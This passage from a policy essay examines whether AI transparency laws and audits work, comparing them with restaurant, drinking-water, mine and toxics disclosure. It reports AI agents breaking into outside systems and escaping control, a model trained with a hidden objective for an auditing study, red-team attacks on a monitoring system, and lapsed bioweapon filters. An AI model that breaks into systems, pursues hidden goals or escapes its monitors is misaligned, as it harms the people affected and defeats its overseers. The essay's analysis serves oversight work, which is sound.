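If *p* is 10 per cent and the test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about half of one per cent. If the test catches only 40 per cent, the chance is still about 6 per cent after a pass. In either case, the developer would truthfully write, "We tested for this ability and did not find it."

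An auditor who checks only whether that sentence is true will miss the problem. To estimate *d*, someone has to plant a known fault and see whether the testers find it. Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an auditor with a customer's level of access may find very little.

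Evaluators can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing this inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

Developers can be wrong about simpler matters than a model's intentions, such as how many incidents have occurred. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The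 company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The July total was wrong, though there is no sign that the statement was dishonest. Anthropic discovered the error because an outsider had asked for the records.

Worse, the August risk report revealed a gap in the filters that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters did not run on 133 million conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If asked during those months, its managers would probably have said, sincerely but wrongly, that the filters were on. PwC's method would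 have been a poor way to find the gap because it started from management's description of its controls. An auditor who took a random sample of conversations and checked whether the filters had run on each might have found it quickly.

SB 53 deals with dishonest disclosures better than with honest mistakes. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is fair to developers, who should not be fined for missing something nobody knew. But the exception can also protect a company that uses a weak test, as long as choosing that test was reasonable. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish how often their tests catch deliberately planted faults.

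### Whistleblowers

The public learned the full story of Cambridge Analytica from Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the company and took his documents to newspapers in 2018. Insiders can reveal what auditors do not think to ask about, such as a test a company ran and left out of its report.

SB 53 gives certain employees of frontier developers strong protection for speaking up. A developer may not punish them for it or use contracts to silence them. An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

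But those people are only the company's safety staff, not its contractors or most of the engineers who build the models. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. Much of what might worry an engineer at an AI company is legal, though. If the company runs a dangerous experiment that its framework allows, an engineer outside the safety team who reports it may have no protection under either law.

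Protection also depends on what the employee reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. State officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported, and an employee deciding whether to speak up would have to make a similar legal judgement while risking their career. Skadden describes the disclosures protected in Illinois as those about activities that violate that state's Act.

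SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or to an outside evaluator such as METR. There is a good argument for this limit, since a leaked document might explain how to defeat a safeguard. But Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, went to the press and did not work for Facebook. SB 53 would not protect a person in his position at an AI company's business partner.

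Companies can also use money to keep employees quiet. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after this became public in 2024 and caused an outcry. SB 53 would now forbid such an agreement if it stopped a covered employee from making a protected report, but not if it only stopped the employee from talking to journalists.

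None of these protections helps when everyone at the company is mistaken. Until somebody noticed that the contractors' filters were off, no employee could have reported it.

### What an audit against a weak standard is worth

The first requirement TRUSTe listed was that members let people unsubscribe from emails. Federal law already required this, so a site could pass that part of the check just by obeying the law. Illinois's auditors will have a similar difficulty with frameworks that developers wrote for themselves.

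Nathan Calvin of Encode has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the complaint and Amodei's reply that the arrangement is necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor could correctly report that Anthropic had broken no binding commitments on internal use, because the framework contains none. A headline saying that the company had passed its safety audit would then mislead more people than having no audit at all.

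An auditor could still establish whether the tests described in the transparency report took place, whether the results match the company's records, and whether the redactions hide anything important. Under the law, the auditor also makes recommendations, and a developer that ignores the same one three years in a row will look bad in public and perhaps in court.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to spend less time checking companies' claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Competitors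 could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge the evaluators and more easily spot any who were too friendly to the company.

This argument is persuasive about the hardest questions, but dull checks are more valuable than it implies. For eleven months, Anthropic was wrong about whether a filter was switched on, which is a question with a definite answer.

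Cotra's proposal also depends on companies allowing the evidence to be published. She wrote in September that a careful reader of METR's Hugging Face report could interpret the events about as well as she could. Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the key evidence removed. The Illinois legislature could at least ensure that someone in government sees evidence withheld from the public. It could require developers to send the Attorney General the full audit report and exempt the report from public records law, as California already does with its quarterly summaries.

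## Disclosure rules that changed what companies did

An auditor can confirm that everything in a company's disclosure is true even if the company has changed nothing it does. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued that disclosure laws usually achieve little and that "failure is inherent in the technique". They surveyed research on loan terms, consent to medical treatment, contract small print and other areas. They argued that the laws depend on people wanting to make careful decisions, but most people avoid decisions if they can, and the choices are too complicated to explain on a form. A disclosure law also needs legislators, companies and readers each to do several difficult things well. If a law needs five things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, it will work about a third of the time.

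They also think disclosure does harm. A court may be less willing to strike out an oppressive contract term if the company disclosed it correctly, and legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

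They criticize only laws that make a company give standard information to someone who is about to make a choice. Privacy notices fit that description exactly, but a frontier AI framework does not, because nobody reads one to decide whether to accept the risk of a catastrophe. Their worry about complacent legislators applies fully to AI, but most of their evidence concerns a different kind of law.

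In *TMI?*, his review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepted much of its criticism but objected to a general presumption against disclosure. He gave the example of salad dressing. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels, producers usually labeled low-fat dressings but not fatty ones. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. Bubb asked which disclosures work and why, and what Los Angeles had done right with its restaurants.

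### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their latest hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors gave an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the score instead.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspection records and tax data for 13,544 restaurants. They could compare restaurants with and without hygiene grade cards because inspections came at random times and some cities in the county adopted the rule later than others. Where display was compulsory, hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A-grade restaurants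 and 0.7 per cent at B-grade ones, and fell by 1 per cent at C-grade ones.

An A brought a restaurant with average sales about $13,000 a year more than a B. That gave owners a reason to clean the kitchen, but also to plead with the inspector, who might raise a score of 88 to 90. So Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

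Restaurant grading became the most famous success in the field. *Full Disclosure*, the book that the disclosure chain comes from, treated it as a model, and nearly 30 places from Seattle to South Korea later adopted it.

The hospital result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added cases that doctors and laboratories had to report. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch. The outbreak was already dying out when restaurant grading began. In 1998 salmonella cases fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied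 the original method to the other Southern Californian counties, they found much the same apparent effect, though none of those counties had changed its grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in cases in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible for chains with branches in several counties, but it cannot explain why cases were already falling before any restaurant had a grade.

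Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners still seem to have paid attention to the cards. But the hospital figures were the main reason to believe that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors hadn't simply become more lenient. Inspectors elsewhere have been unreliable. In San Diego, Bubb notes, nearly every restaurant got an A, and in New York a restaurant's score one year poorly predicted its score the next.

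Newer evidence suggests that owners respond to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants with the warning were less likely to receive a second one.

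### Drinking-water reports

Water suppliers are a harder test, because their customers cannot go elsewhere. In 1996 Congress required every American community water system to produce an annual report on contaminants in its water and any breaches of the legal limits. Suppliers with 10,000 or more customers had to mail the report to every household, those with more than 500 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request. The first reports covered 1998.

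In their 2008 study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used these size limits to study 517 Massachusetts suppliers, comparing those that had to post their reports with smaller ones that did not. In their summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they report that posting the reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

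The national follow-up is more convincing because of its size. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size limit with a similar one below it, then compared how their violations changed. Health violations fell by about a third among suppliers that had to publish, and the improvement lasted at least the four years they could observe. Mailing the report to households had no reliable extra effect.

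Violations were rare to begin with, so a difference of a third is small in absolute terms. In the raw figures, the difference was about one violation a year for every 26 suppliers. Part of it came from a slight rise in violations at the small suppliers in the comparison group. If something else harmed small suppliers after 1998, the study would overstate the effect of disclosure. Baker and colleagues looked for other rules that began at the same size limits and found only a small assistance fund, which should have helped small suppliers.

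A bigger worry is that the records may be unreliable. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health violations to the national database. Suppliers can also avoid finding a problem by choosing when and where to take samples, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some did. The national study could not check for this, but it did test whether suppliers were adding extra disinfectant, which kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer, and so reduces one kind of violation while risking another. It found no sign that they were.

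Nobody knows exactly why the reports worked. Suppliers had few sales to lose to bottled water, because drinking accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of household use. In 2008 Bennear and Olmstead suspected that suppliers feared political trouble. The national study found that the effect did not vary with customers' income, education, race or politics, which made political pressure seem less likely. Its main explanation was that managers learned to run their systems better. Yet suppliers already knew about their violations, because they had been reporting them to the state for years. Perhaps managers gave them more attention once the whole town could find out. None of these explanations requires many people to read the report, which is encouraging for AI documents that the public will not read.

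### Mine safety in company accounts

American inspectors had been publishing mines' safety records for years before Congress required mine owners to disclose them to investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include violations, orders, proposed penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) also requires a prompt filing when a company receives certain serious orders.

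Because the facts were already public, the rule's effects could show only whether it matters where a company discloses them. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and two colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to other mines. Their data covered 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At the mines with registered owners, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, relative to the other mines.

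Labour productivity also fell. This is a drawback, but it makes the safety gains more believable, because a company that had only improved its paperwork would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

The pressure seems to have come from investors. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 per cent when it disclosed an order about an imminent danger. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $3.9 million, nearly four times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

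The main weakness is that Congress did not choose the companies at random. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was listed, and the directors of other listed companies may have improved safety because they feared a similar disaster.

A different complaint from mine owners, made in an article in the trade magazine Coal People, was that companies must disclose citations even if the authorities later reduce or cancel them. This can be unfair to a particular mine, but if companies could leave out any citation they said they hoped to overturn, many would say so just to avoid disclosing it.

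### The Toxics Release Inventory

Supporters of disclosure often mention the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories above a certain size must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

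The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the government first released the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

But the factories mostly estimated their own releases. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller found in 1998 that some of the largest decreases were only changes on paper, as when a factory redefined its recycling as part of production and stopped counting the waste. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with data from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the monitor readings. Bennear pointed out that when a factory's use of a chemical falls just below the reporting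 threshold, its releases of that chemical drop out of the inventory as if they had stopped. She calculated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Other laws changed during the same years. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and governments were phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including some on the list. Every large factory had to start reporting at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. Some of the reduction was probably real, but the inventory is weaker evidence than the water or mine studies.

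### What the stronger cases share

| | Drinking water | Mines | Restaurant grades | Toxics inventory | Frontier AI in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | Federal regulator | Federal regulator | County | Regulator sets the units; factories estimate | Each developer |
| What does the company disclose? | Contaminants and breaches | Violations, orders, proposed penalties and deaths | Inspection result | Pounds released | Plans, test summaries and, privately, incidents |
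| Can readers compare companies? | Yes, against the same limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, roughly | Seldom |
| Who can act on it? | State regulators and voters | Inspectors and investors | Inspectors and diners | Investors and neighbours | Attorney General |
| Does it reveal breaches of an outside standard? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | No, only of the developer's own framework |

Nobody has tested these features one at a time, and a law can have several and still fail. New York City's hiring audits use a standard ratio, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. American food labels use standard units, but regulators rarely check the labels. The Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, according to Shen and colleagues.

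In both of the best-supported cases, water and mines, someone other than the company decided what counted as a violation, and disclosure made breaches of existing rules known to a wider audience. Bennear and Olmstead say that the water reports complement the legal limits rather than replace them. California's AI law has no such limits for its disclosures to complement.

### What AI developers could disclose now

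Comparison is the easiest feature to supply, because there are only a dozen or so large developers and the Foundation Model Transparency Index already scores them on the same questions. But the law would have to prescribe a standard format. California's training-data law did not, and Shen and colleagues note that critics called the state's earlier privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format, "functionally useless".

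Companies would also need to report incidents against a common denominator. The mine study counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine did not look worse just because inspectors spent longer there. Anthropic at first disclosed three break-ins, while California says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times. These counts don't show which company has the better record. It would be more informative to report incidents per million hours of agents' work, along with the share of that work the company had checked.

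Some readers, such as the EU's AI Office and California's Attorney General, have the power to act. But investors, who mattered in the mine study, cannot see the confidential incident reports that developers file with California. Congress could require developers that file with the SEC to include serious incidents in their financial reports, as mine owners do with citations. This would probably work less well than it did for mines, because government inspectors issued those citations, while AI developers would be reporting on themselves, as factories did for the toxics inventory.

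No one can yet measure catastrophic risk in a standard way. Bommasani and colleagues referred to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Officials could require every developer to run the same tests, but there is no agreed formula for converting the results into a probability of disaster.

Counting disasters is not a workable test either, because even a careless developer may go years without one. If a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance, the careless developer has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careful one about 99 per cent. Someone who initially thought a company equally likely to be either would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still put the chance that it was careless at 48 per cent. The national water study, by contrast, covered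 nearly 64,000 health violations.

Water regulation suggests a way around this. Most violations are warning signs, since a supplier breaks the rules when bacteria exceed a limit, whether or not anyone falls ill. About a quarter of the health violations in the national study were failures to follow a required treatment method rather than measured excesses. Failing to take a sample on time is also a violation, so a supplier can't keep a clean record by not testing.

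AI law could do the same for events and procedures that people can already recognise. A developer could publish yearly counts of its agents' break-ins and escapes, and the share of internal use that ran without the monitoring it had promised. Inspectors could check a sample of the logs. Break-ins already have a rough legal standard because the law forbids people to commit them, though it is less clear how statutes that require intent apply to a company whose agent breaks in unasked. Legislators would have to write the standard for monitoring.

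These figures would measure carefulness and control, which account for only part of the risk. A developer could have no break-ins on record and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies would also concentrate on whatever the law counted. When heart surgeons were given report cards, researchers found that hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients. An AI developer could likewise lower its incident rate by giving its agents many more hours of trivial work, so regulators would have to report risky work separately.

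### Has disclosure already changed what AI developers do?

The AI laws have changed what developers publish. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all produced frameworks for SB 53, and the three largest companies to respond to the training-data law posted summaries they might not otherwise have published. These documents show that companies complied, but not that they behaved more safely. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after SB 53 made them binding. Anthropic's SB 53 framework is thinner than its voluntary policy, so the legal duty may have made its binding promises more cautious.

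The best examples of companies changing what they did come from outside scrutiny that no disclosure law required. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting records for METR, and OpenAI says it fixed weaknesses in its monitoring system after METR and Redwood Research attacked it. In both cases, outside experts found, or led the company to find, a specific problem it could fix. These are only two cases, and both companies had invited the scrutiny.

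Nobody appears to have done a study of AI like the one Baker and colleagues did of water, and it would be difficult. California's law is less than a year old and covers very few companies. Too few developers have revenue near the $500 million limit to compare those just above it with those just below. Comparing states would fail too, because the companies release the same models everywhere. The incidents of summer 2026 also gave every developer a reason to be more careful, regardless of the law.

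California could at least make a before-and-after comparison possible by collecting the same few figures on incidents and monitoring from each large developer now, before it tightens the law in 2027. The water researchers could measure the effect of the 1998 reports only because suppliers had been recording violations long before they had to tell customers about them.
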